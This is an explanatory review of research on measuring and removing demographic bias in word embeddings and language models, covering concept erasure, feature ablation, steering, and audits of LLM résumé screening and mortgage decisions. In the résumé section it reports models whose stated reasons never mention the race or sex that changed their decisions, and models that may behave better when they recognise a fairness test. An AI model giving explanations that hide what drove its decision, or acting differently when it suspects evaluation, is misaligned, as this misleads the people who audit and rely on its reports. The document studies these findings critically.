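| Nurse | 0.6, 0.48, 0.64 | 0, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Receptionist | 0.6, −0.48, 0.64 | 0, −0.6, 0.8 |
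| Surgeon | −0.6, 0.48, −0.64 | 0, 0.6, −0.8 |
| Captain | −0.6, −0.48, −0.64 | 0, −0.6, −0.8 |

Every word now has a projection of zero on the gender direction, but the sign of the third coordinate still shows its original bias. "Nurse" is also still closer to "receptionist" than to "surgeon". Multiplying the corrected vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives "nurse" a similarity of 0.28 with "receptionist" and −0.28 with "surgeon". A real embedding has hundreds of directions in which traces of bias can remain.

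Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They worry less about analogies than about software such as a résumé classifier trained on biased hiring records, which could learn to favour words associated with men even if it is never given an applicant's gender.

Their tests used strongly biased words, so the original bias of weakly biased words may be harder to recover. Some of the clustering may also be legitimate. "Chemist" belongs near other scientific terms because of its meaning, even if many of those terms originally leaned male.

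### Repeating the projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data choose which directions to delete. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection*, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If its weights form the vector u, the method replaces each word vector x with

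x′ = x − (x·u)u ÷ ‖u‖²

The classifier's weighted sum is then zero for every word. The vectors with this property make up the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name. The method then trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict gender better than guessing. In the example above, a classifier trained on the corrected vectors would use the care coordinate, and the next projection would delete it.

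After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions helped, as did removing more of them. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions lowered it only to 80.7%.

But a small neural network, which can combine coordinates in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The kind of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors.

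Ravfogel and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They used vectors from BERT, a language model that represents a whole passage. The typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

In another experiment, on predicting the sentiment of tweets, erasing race reduced accuracy more when the writers' dialect was more strongly correlated with sentiment. When African American English made up half of the positive tweets, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When it made up 80%, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, though the gap in true positive rates also shrank from 0.45 to 0.15.

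Applying dozens of projections can damage useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the groups' average vectors, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as dozens did and disturbed other relationships between words less.

### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear model can predict a group better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual (convex) training losses, if and only if every group has the same average vector. Erasing an attribute from linear models therefore means making the averages equal. The method, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, does so with the formula

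r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all vectors. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the group averages equal. Of all edits of this type that do so, this one changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. For two groups it deletes a single direction.

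Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a vector has one coordinate, which is 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, equally often, for women. Both groups average 0, so a linear model trained in the usual way learns nothing, but a model that squares the coordinate can identify every woman. A cut-off at 0.5 would also classify 75% of people correctly if there were equal numbers of men and women. This is possible because the guarantee covers training loss, not accuracy.

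*Shielded Representations* (2023) goes beyond linear protection by using neural network classifiers to guide the projections. *LEACE* notes that earlier nonlinear erasers, built to defeat one kind of classifier, often failed against others. It conjectures that protecting an attribute from every possible classifier without destroying useful information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

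On the biographies, *LEACE* reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement, even though the new classifier was linear and the guarantee still held.

### Erased overall, readable within a profession

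A likely explanation is that the guarantee applies to everyone as a whole group, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two can conflict.

Suppose a score is 1 for every nurse and 0 for everyone else, so it doesn't distinguish men from women within a profession. If 20% of the women and 5% of the men are nurses, women average 0.20 and men 0.05. LEACE requires these averages to be equal. Adding 0.15 to every man's score would equalize them, but male nurses would then score 1.15 and female nurses 1, so the score would reveal every nurse's sex. When the attribute and the task are associated, no linear score can have equal averages overall, have equal averages within each profession, and still help predict the profession. The added 0.15 is an offset applied by group, so erasing gender from the whole population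 can amount to offsetting it.

Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed part of this problem, so in their biography experiment they trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession, chosen at random. A method by He and colleagues instead adapts LEACE to equalise the averages within each task group in one step. They tested it on hospital X-rays, aiming to keep the diagnosis of a collapsed lung but hide whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

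After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear models had lost under LEACE, and its leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The study is about privacy, so it doesn't show whether the method would make decisions fairer. Like LEACE's, the method's guarantee holds only for linear models and only on the data used to fit the eraser. Researchers have since tried a related technique, affine editing, on language models that make hiring decisions.

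### Balanced data on top of a biased embedding

An embedding can also treat groups unequally because it has learned too little about one of them. In *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022) removed 90% of the training images for 50 randomly chosen bird species, then trained networks to place similar pictures of birds close together. They then froze the embedding and trained a new classifier on it with the original, balanced set of images.

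The balanced data did not close the gap. Accuracy was 13 to 18 percentage points lower for the species with few images in the original training, depending on the training method. When the embedding was also trained on balanced data, the gap was about 2 points. The classifier was limited to the embedding's features, which were probably too coarse to tell the rarer birds apart.

In the MIT News article *Injecting fairness into machine-learning models*, Zewe (2022) describes such bias as "impossible to fix" afterwards. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it kept the embedding frozen and its groups were bird species. Retraining the embedding on balanced images might still help.

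Dullerud and colleagues proposed a remedy applied during training. It trains a second embedding for the sensitive attribute, pushes the main embedding to be uncorrelated with the second, and then discards the second. On a dataset of celebrity faces, this narrowed the gap between skin tones in the embedding but widened the gap in the final classifier's accuracy from 8 to 13 points. People with the darkest skin made up less than 1% of the images, so the network may have had too few examples to learn their other features.

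### Switching off features in a language model

Erasing gender or race completely can also remove knowledge that a model needs, for example to recognise from a name that a text is about a woman. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to remove stereotypes about professions from Google's Gemma-2-9B without this side effect. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

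They asked the model to assign a race or gender to names, and a race, gender or education level to 41 professions. They selected 100 features per layer, by either *attribution* or *correlation*, and set them to zero. Attribution picks the features that most affect the probability of the model's answer. Correlation picks those whose activity most closely follows a demographic label.

The measure of bias was the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution. For race and gender, the reference was an equal share for each group, and for education it was US labour statistics.

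| Features switched off | Selected by | Names recognised correctly | Change in bias about professions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Gender | Attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Education | Attribution | Not applicable | +75.5% |
| Education | Correlation | Not applicable | −30.7% |

The race result suggests that the model's stereotypes depend partly on different features from those it uses to recognise names. Racial bias fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters, which the average does not show. The gender effect was small, and most professions did not change. Switching off gender features worked better on a separate test of whether the model could work out whom a pronoun refers to. On questions whose answer contradicts a stereotype, switching off features chosen by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%.

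Shan and Mueller call the failure on education *prior collapse*. A prior is what a model would guess without information about the specific case, and here that guess was a bachelor's degree. Before the intervention, the model assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, but afterwards it always chose a bachelor's. For counsellors, the share assigned a master's fell from 75% to zero. The deleted features had evidently helped the model tell professions apart, so without them it fell back on the most common answer.

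The choice of features also depended on the prompt's wording. The results in the table come from prompts that asked for the label after each name or profession. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label first, every way of switching off race features increased racial bias and made name recognition less accurate.

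## Language models that screen résumés

Some employers now use language models to decide which applicants to interview. Researchers test these models the way economists have long tested human recruiters, by submitting résumés that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex. US recruiters have tended to favour White names in such tests. Many recent language models slightly favour Black and female names instead, possibly because their developers overcorrected.

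### Fourteen models and the same résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real American postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model evaluated one applicant at a time and output yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

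GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected résumés with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-coded names. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American firms had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names and four showed no significant gap, though two of the nine results could easily be due to chance given the number of tests.

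The table shows six of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White-coded names. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

| Model | Released | Share of applicants accepted | Gap, in points | Pairs with different answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
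| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini has no significant gap between White-coded and Black-coded applicants, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The White-coded applicant won 871 of these pairs and the Black-coded applicant won 904, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random variation in the model's answers. In the rest, individual names still affected who got an interview, even though neither race gained overall.

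The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) had already found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

### Did developers overcorrect?

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, and can pick up the biases of the people who wrote it. In *post-training*, developers teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. If they push too hard against bias towards White men, the model may end up favouring other groups, and later versions may correct this. The gap in OpenAI's models went from +2.12 to −0.61 and then to about zero, which fits this explanation.

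Gao and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, but they can't confirm it because they tested only one model from 2023 and compared finished products that differ in size, data and much else besides post-training. The later improvement is also hard to see in models from companies other than OpenAI. GLM-5.1, the newest model they tested, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names.

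*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found slight preferences for women and non-White candidates. The researchers suspected that these came from post-training but said the cause was unclear. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes the same research on 11 models and warns against treating the reversal as a "fairness fix".

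A better test is to compare the same model before and after post-training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, did this with ten open models, which had to choose between two applicants for each job. On average, post-training shifted the models' choices by 1.5 points towards Black-coded names and 1.1 points towards female ones. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the average shift on race was close to zero. Gemma 3 went from a 7.1-point bias against Black-coded names to almost none, and Granite 4 from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 point in their favour.

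Post-training overcorrected in the strict sense in only two of the ten models, Granite 4 and Qwen 3.5, where it turned a bias against Black-coded names into a preference for them of about one point. Five models already favoured Black-coded names before post-training, which eliminated the preference in three of them (Olmo 3, Ernie 4.5 and Nemotron Nano 3). The comparison is imperfect because qualifications also had less influence on the models' outputs before post-training. Still, it suggests overcorrection in post-training explains some of these preferences but probably not most of them.

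### Instructions that fail in realistic settings

An employer who finds a bias can tell the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, one of which ruled out discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups. In simple tests with a résumé and a short prompt, the instructions reduced the gaps between groups to nearly zero.

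The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The same instructions were still in the prompt, but interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. For example, adding a description of Meta increased Mistral Small's gap by race from 2 to 11 points. Removing all the language about diversity from that description made little difference to the commercial models' gaps.

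Small changes to the task also had large effects. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for a short explanation before the answer eliminated the gap, but it came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks checked 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and found that none of the model's explanations acknowledged either. In one case, the model was given the same military résumé under two names. It accepted "Tamika Williams" on the stated grounds that her skills were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker" partly on the grounds that he lacked experience at modern technology companies.

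*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used the same résumés and a program that automatically generates and tests possible biases. It found that models favored Black and female candidates by about 3 to 5 points but rarely cited race or sex as a reason. In other versions of the test, the models' explanations did discuss race or sex, so explanations sometimes reveal a bias, but employers can't rely on them to do so.

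Human reviewers may not catch the bias either. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI system. People showed little bias when they chose on their own, but they tended to copy whatever bias the system had when they saw its recommendations.

### Steering and affine editing

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each word or part of a word. To find a direction for race, they averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about White people, and took the difference between the two averages. They then divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1, which gives a vector u. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

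A developer can use such a direction in two ways. *Steering* adds a fixed amount α of it to every activation v:

v′ = v + αu

*Affine editing* sets the activation's component along u to a chosen value b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Karvonen and Marks set b to the midpoint between the two groups' average components. Setting b to zero would instead delete the component, as the 2016 method did with gender in word vectors.

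Suppose the direction runs from Black-coded to White-coded names. Two applicants with Black-coded names have components of 1 and 3 along it, and two with White-coded names have components of 5 and 7. The group averages are 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4.

| Applicant's name | Original | Steering by −2 | Component deleted | Affine editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-coded, strong signal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
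| Black-coded, weak signal | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| White-coded, weak signal | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| White-coded, strong signal | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Gap between group averages | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Steering moves everyone by the same amount, so the gap stays at 4, but steering can still change who gets hired. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a vector for expertise and changed the hiring rates of every model it tested. To close the gap in the table by steering, a developer would have to add 2 for Black-coded names and subtract 2 for White-coded ones. This would offset the bias by using each applicant's race, which US law probably forbids in hiring.

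Affine editing applies the same formula to every applicant and doesn't require knowing anyone's race. It comes closer to removal, because the model can no longer use this component to tell applicants apart. Deleting the component would have the same effect, but it would set every applicant's value to 0, which is outside the model's normal range. In early trials, deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

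The edit leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer has to apply it at every layer and every word whenever the model runs. Traces of race may also remain in other directions, as they did after concept erasure in word vectors. An employer that uses a commercial model usually can't make the edit because it has no access to the model's activations.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

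With affine editing, the gaps in the realistic tests were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit worked on real résumés and longer prompts even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of artificial scenarios.

The edit also worked when the résumés had no names. The researchers added membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit greatly reduced this preference. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college, although a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

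The table shows two possible drawbacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects. The interview rates come from the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU score | Share of candidates offered an interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
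| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on MMLU. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting the bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Even if its gaps by race and by sex had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured candidates would have added only about 12 points to the average. The edit probably also raised this model's interview rates for every group. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, interview rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

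### When the averages hide a subgroup

Affine editing treats race and sex as two separate directions, and Karvonen and Marks did not examine combinations of them. An, Huang and colleagues show why combinations matter in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). In their later summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report how five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications from 0 to 100. All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than equally qualified White men.

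With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black women scored 0.38 points above White men and White women 0.22 above them, while Black men scored 0.30 below them. Averaged over both sexes, Black candidates were only 0.07 points behind White ones, so an audit by race alone would find almost nothing. Suppose a developer closes both average gaps by adding 0.07 points to every Black candidate's score and 0.45 to every man's:

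| Group | Original score, relative to White men | After both corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | +0.38 | +0.45 |
| White women | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| White men | 0 | +0.45 |
| Black men | −0.30 | +0.22 |

Black and White candidates now have the same average score, and so do men and women. But Black men still average 0.23 points lower than White men, and White women average 0.23 points lower than Black women. The corrections closed only about a quarter of the gap between Black and White men. To close the remaining gaps, a developer would have to measure and correct all four groups separately, or find out why the model gives Black men lower scores.

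These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would qualify. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would raise Black women's chances of qualifying by 1.7 percentage points and White women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4.

The study also casts doubt on a reversal after 2023. It found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and one asked for scores while the other asked for a yes or no. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only 2023 model in the 2026 audit, the audit has no reliable baseline for a trend.

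The worst-off group also varies between studies. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) names a different group in its title.

A correction may not cover every attribute. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models 3.6 points less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted this way. In Olmo 3, the penalty for older applicants grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points during fine-tuning on example answers, the same stage in which the model's preference for Black-coded names disappeared.

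If many employers use similar models, the same people may be turned down everywhere. The share of applicants that at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it, mainly because the models agreed more about who was qualified. However, the share after post-training was higher for older applicants (20.1%) than for younger ones (14.5%).

### Tests of newer models

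In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons by race or sex. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-coded and White-coded names at almost the same rate (a difference of 0.2 points). When the models ranked four different applicants, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race or sex.

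Models may behave better when they recognise a test. When the models saw the same application under four names, they ranked all four equally every time. When the researchers asked what this kind of request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They never said this about a request with a single application, so recognition is a less likely explanation for the equal shortlisting rates. A bigger limitation is that the prompts were short and lacked the company details that brought out the bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

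Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared ten groups of names and found no significant differences in MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B, but 29 in Nemotron-3-Ultra. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found a significant preference for women in four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Models do not always favour disadvantaged groups. In another experiment at the University of Washington, three models that ranked résumés favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and never preferred Black men's names to White men's. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advertisement can lower the scores of women or non-White candidates. When the wording lowers women's scores, a fixed offset against a preference for women would lower them further.

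An employer can't easily avoid the problem by choosing the least biased model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten auditing tools to ten leading models and found that the tools generally ranked the models' bias differently.

### Is a preference for disadvantaged groups unfair?

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, and treat its fairness as a separate question. Someone could defend a small preference for Black candidates as a counterweight to discrimination elsewhere. GLM-5.1's 1.6-point preference is as large as the human recruiters' preference for White names in the field experiment. If half of employers used this model and the other half relied on recruiters like those, the two biases would roughly cancel out across the labour market. Equal qualifications may also be stronger evidence of ability in someone who had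 to overcome discrimination to earn them.

Gao and colleagues reject a preference in either direction, because a screener should treat equally qualified people equally. The candidate who loses an interview to an offsetting preference is usually not responsible for the discrimination, and a name is a poor guide to who has suffered from it. The preference may also fail to help the people harmed, because human discrimination varies greatly between employers. A Black applicant turned away by a biased firm gains nothing unless they also apply to a firm that uses the model.

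A preference is easier to justify when an employer chooses it openly, as EU law sometimes allows when two candidates are equally qualified. The preferences in these tests are much harder to justify because nobody decided how large they should be, they persisted when the prompt prohibited them, and their size depended on details such as the description of the company. In An and colleagues' study, the models' preferences helped White women and hurt Black men, which is hard to defend as compensation for racial discrimination.

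## Language models with equal outputs and unequal internal associations

The résumé-screening biases were visible in the models' decisions, but suppression can leave a model that treats two groups equally while still internally associating one with a worse outcome. Researchers have found many signs of this in language models but have had more trouble showing that an internal difference between groups is a bias.

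### Fifteen hundred pairs of mortgage applications

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Both work at the Bank of England, but their preliminary paper gives their own views.

Researchers created 1,500 pairs of loan applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The model could only answer A (approve) or B (deny). It approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two applicants got different decisions in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the White name and 10 the Black one. The model's confidence in its decisions was also about the same for both groups.

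To look inside the model, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, just before it answered. At each of the 48 layers, they calculated

μ = average of (activations with the Black name − activations with the White name)

The length of μ measures how far apart the two groups are on average. It grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies information about race, learns not to use it, and reduces it just before answering.

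The raw lengths probably exaggerate this pattern. μ was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of its growth between those layers may reflect the growth of the activations. The drop at the end could also be partly a change of scale. The activations for the two applications in a pair pointed in slightly less similar directions in the last layer than before it, which would be surprising if the model had just erased the difference between them.

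### Putting the difference back

Tripathy and Buckmann then tested whether the difference could affect decisions. They used steering, adding μ to the activations at one layer, multiplied by up to 40. They did this for 100 pairs of applications:

| Applications | Steered towards | Effect on decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 with White names, approved | Black names | Almost all became denials at middle layers |
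| 31 with Black names, approved | White names | No significant change |
| 68 with White names, denied | Black names | No significant change |
| 69 with Black names, denied | White names | Much weaker effect |

The reversals occurred at layers 18 to 24, with the largest multiplier. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

If μ simply made the model more or less favourable to an applicant, steering in the opposite direction should have turned many denials into approvals. It rarely did, so Tripathy and Buckmann describe the hidden bias as asymmetric. A simpler possible explanation is that many of the denied applications, which made up more than two thirds of the total, were too far from approval for steering to change the decision.

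Adding μ had a weak effect in late layers, even though μ was longest there. The late difference could be noise or information that the late layers no longer use. To find out, Tripathy and Buckmann took μ from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24, where the model was sensitive to steering. With the vector from layer 46, a multiplier of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. At the same multiplier, the vectors from layers 44 and 46 reversed more decisions than layer 24's own vector did.

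This shows that the late vectors can affect decisions, but not that they carry a stronger racial signal. Suppose μ has a length of 100 at layer 24 and 1,200 at layer 46. A multiplier of 10 adds a vector of length 1,000 at layer 24 and 12,000 at layer 46. The later vector could reverse more decisions just because it is longer. A fairer test would use vectors of the same length at both layers.

The placebo tests have a similar weakness. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs in which both names were typically Black or both typically White. The average differences were much smaller, even relative to the activations, and reversed far fewer decisions. Ordinary variation between names therefore does not explain μ. But the placebo vectors were also shorter, so they were likely to have less effect anyway. The second row of the table controls better for length, because it used the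 same vector with the opposite sign. Approvals did not turn into denials, so a large change to the activations does not always lead to a denial.

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also approved both groups at similar rates while the internal difference grew through their layers. In Qwen, steering had the most effect on applications with Black names, the opposite of Gemma, and it worked in later layers. If Qwen and Gemma had absorbed the same prejudice from their training text, one might expect steering to have the most effect on the same group in both. In Llama, steering did not reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the two permitted answers together received less than half of the model's probability, a sign that steering had disrupted the model more generally.

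### Before and after alignment

Describing this as suppression implies that the model was biased before its developers trained it to behave fairly. Tripathy and Buckmann could not check whether it was, because the base version of Gemma, which lacks that training, approved every application regardless of credit risk.

Sun and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B using 9,232 prompts they wrote, some explicit and some implicit. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed with a statement, such as one linking "black" to "revolver". An unbiased model would never agree, so it would score 0%. In the implicit prompts, they asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would match "black" with the negative word half the time, so it would score 50%.

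| Test | Unbiased score | Base model | Aligned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias, but it moved the implicit score from 14 points above neutral to 41.

When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake in the implicit prompts, the aligned model's score fell to 38.5%, meaning that it gave the negative words more often to White names. When the prompts made clear that "black" and "white" were colours, it scored 93.6%, almost the same as without the clarification. The model seems to have treated the ambiguous words as colours.

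That makes the 91.4% harder to interpret. "Black" has negative meanings in English phrases that have nothing to do with race, such as "black mark", and the model may have learned those associations. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That criterion makes sense if the concern is how the text affects readers, but the resulting figure is weaker evidence that the model associates Black people with guilt or weapons, especially as the names produced no such pattern.

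They investigated the cause in the smaller Llama 3 8B. When they changed its activations so that "black" and "white" clearly represented race, implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to represent the words as racial terms lowered it to 42.4%, slightly past neutral. This fits their view that safety training fails when a model does not represent race. But the aligned 8B model still scored 61.1% on the explicit test, so it did not appear fair even when asked directly. The explanation may therefore not hold for the 70B model.

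### One model, several verdicts

The averages that Kumar and colleagues found across seven models hide large differences between them. Their roughly 45,000 prompts covered nine types of bias, including race, caste, religion and health. The table shows how often three of the models chose the stereotypical option when they answered:

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok-4.1, non-reasoning |
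| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose between two people | 91.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Say which scenario is more plausible | 15.6% | 69.6% | 81.8% |
| Complete a sentence | 87.1% | 57.4% | 99.4% |
| Fill in a blank | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Choose how a story continues | 14.9% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| Assign two people to roles | 48.3% | 7.0% | 89.1% |

An auditor could call Claude Haiku 4.5 heavily biased or biased in the opposite direction, depending on the task.

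Kumar and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses bias in tasks that resemble a bias test but leaves it in other tasks. Their averages support this only in part. Kumar and colleagues class the first two tasks in the table as explicit and the other four as implicit, and four of the seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, gave more stereotypical answers on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones.

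The refusals are better evidence of suppression. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 13.6% of prompts that asked them to match a racial group with a negative description, but only 3.4% of those with a positive one. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group in both cases. A model that refuses to call one caste polluted but readily calls another pure has learned to avoid insults, but its answers still reflect the ranking behind them.

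Some of the prompts may measure knowledge of stereotypes instead of bias. In the role task, models were told to follow common perceptions in society, and in the fill-in-the-blank task, they were told to make the most logical choice. Someone who rejects the caste system could still know which caste is traditionally regarded as pure.

### Giving the model a kinder personality

Instructions can also change how a model sounds without changing its associations. Earlier research suggested that prompting a model to be agreeable or honest might make it less biased. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, using three tests of bias and 12 personas, each high or low on one of six personality traits.

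In the first test, the text never gave enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer was always "unknown". A score of 100 means the model always gave the stereotypical answer instead. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on race and gender but 70 on physical appearance. The personas generally left such biases in place or made them worse.

In the second test, the models continued sentences about people from different groups, and software rated how positive the text was. Personas often made the text more positive for every group without closing the gaps between groups. Feng and colleagues compared these gaps 144 times and found changes larger than chance would explain in only a small minority of cases. GPT-4o-mini's racial gap narrowed under some personas, but its religious gap widened under others.

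The third test was word association. The score is the share of words a model matches with a marginalised group that are negative, plus the share of words it matches with a mainstream group that are positive, minus 1. If both shares are 90%, the score is 0.8. Random matching gives 0, and matching every word stereotypically gives 1. The three models scored 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93 without a persona, and most scores were the same with one.

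Feng and colleagues describe word association as a deeper level of the model, but all three of their tests measure outputs, so the results don't show where in the model the bias is. They do show that a short persona prompt is a poor way to reduce bias. Longer instructions or further training might work better.

### When an internal difference is a bias

A model needs some representation of race to understand a news story about segregation, or to recognise discrimination when a user describes it. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should eliminate such representations. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, making a model more aware of race reduced its bias. A difference between the activations for Black and White names therefore does not by itself show bias.

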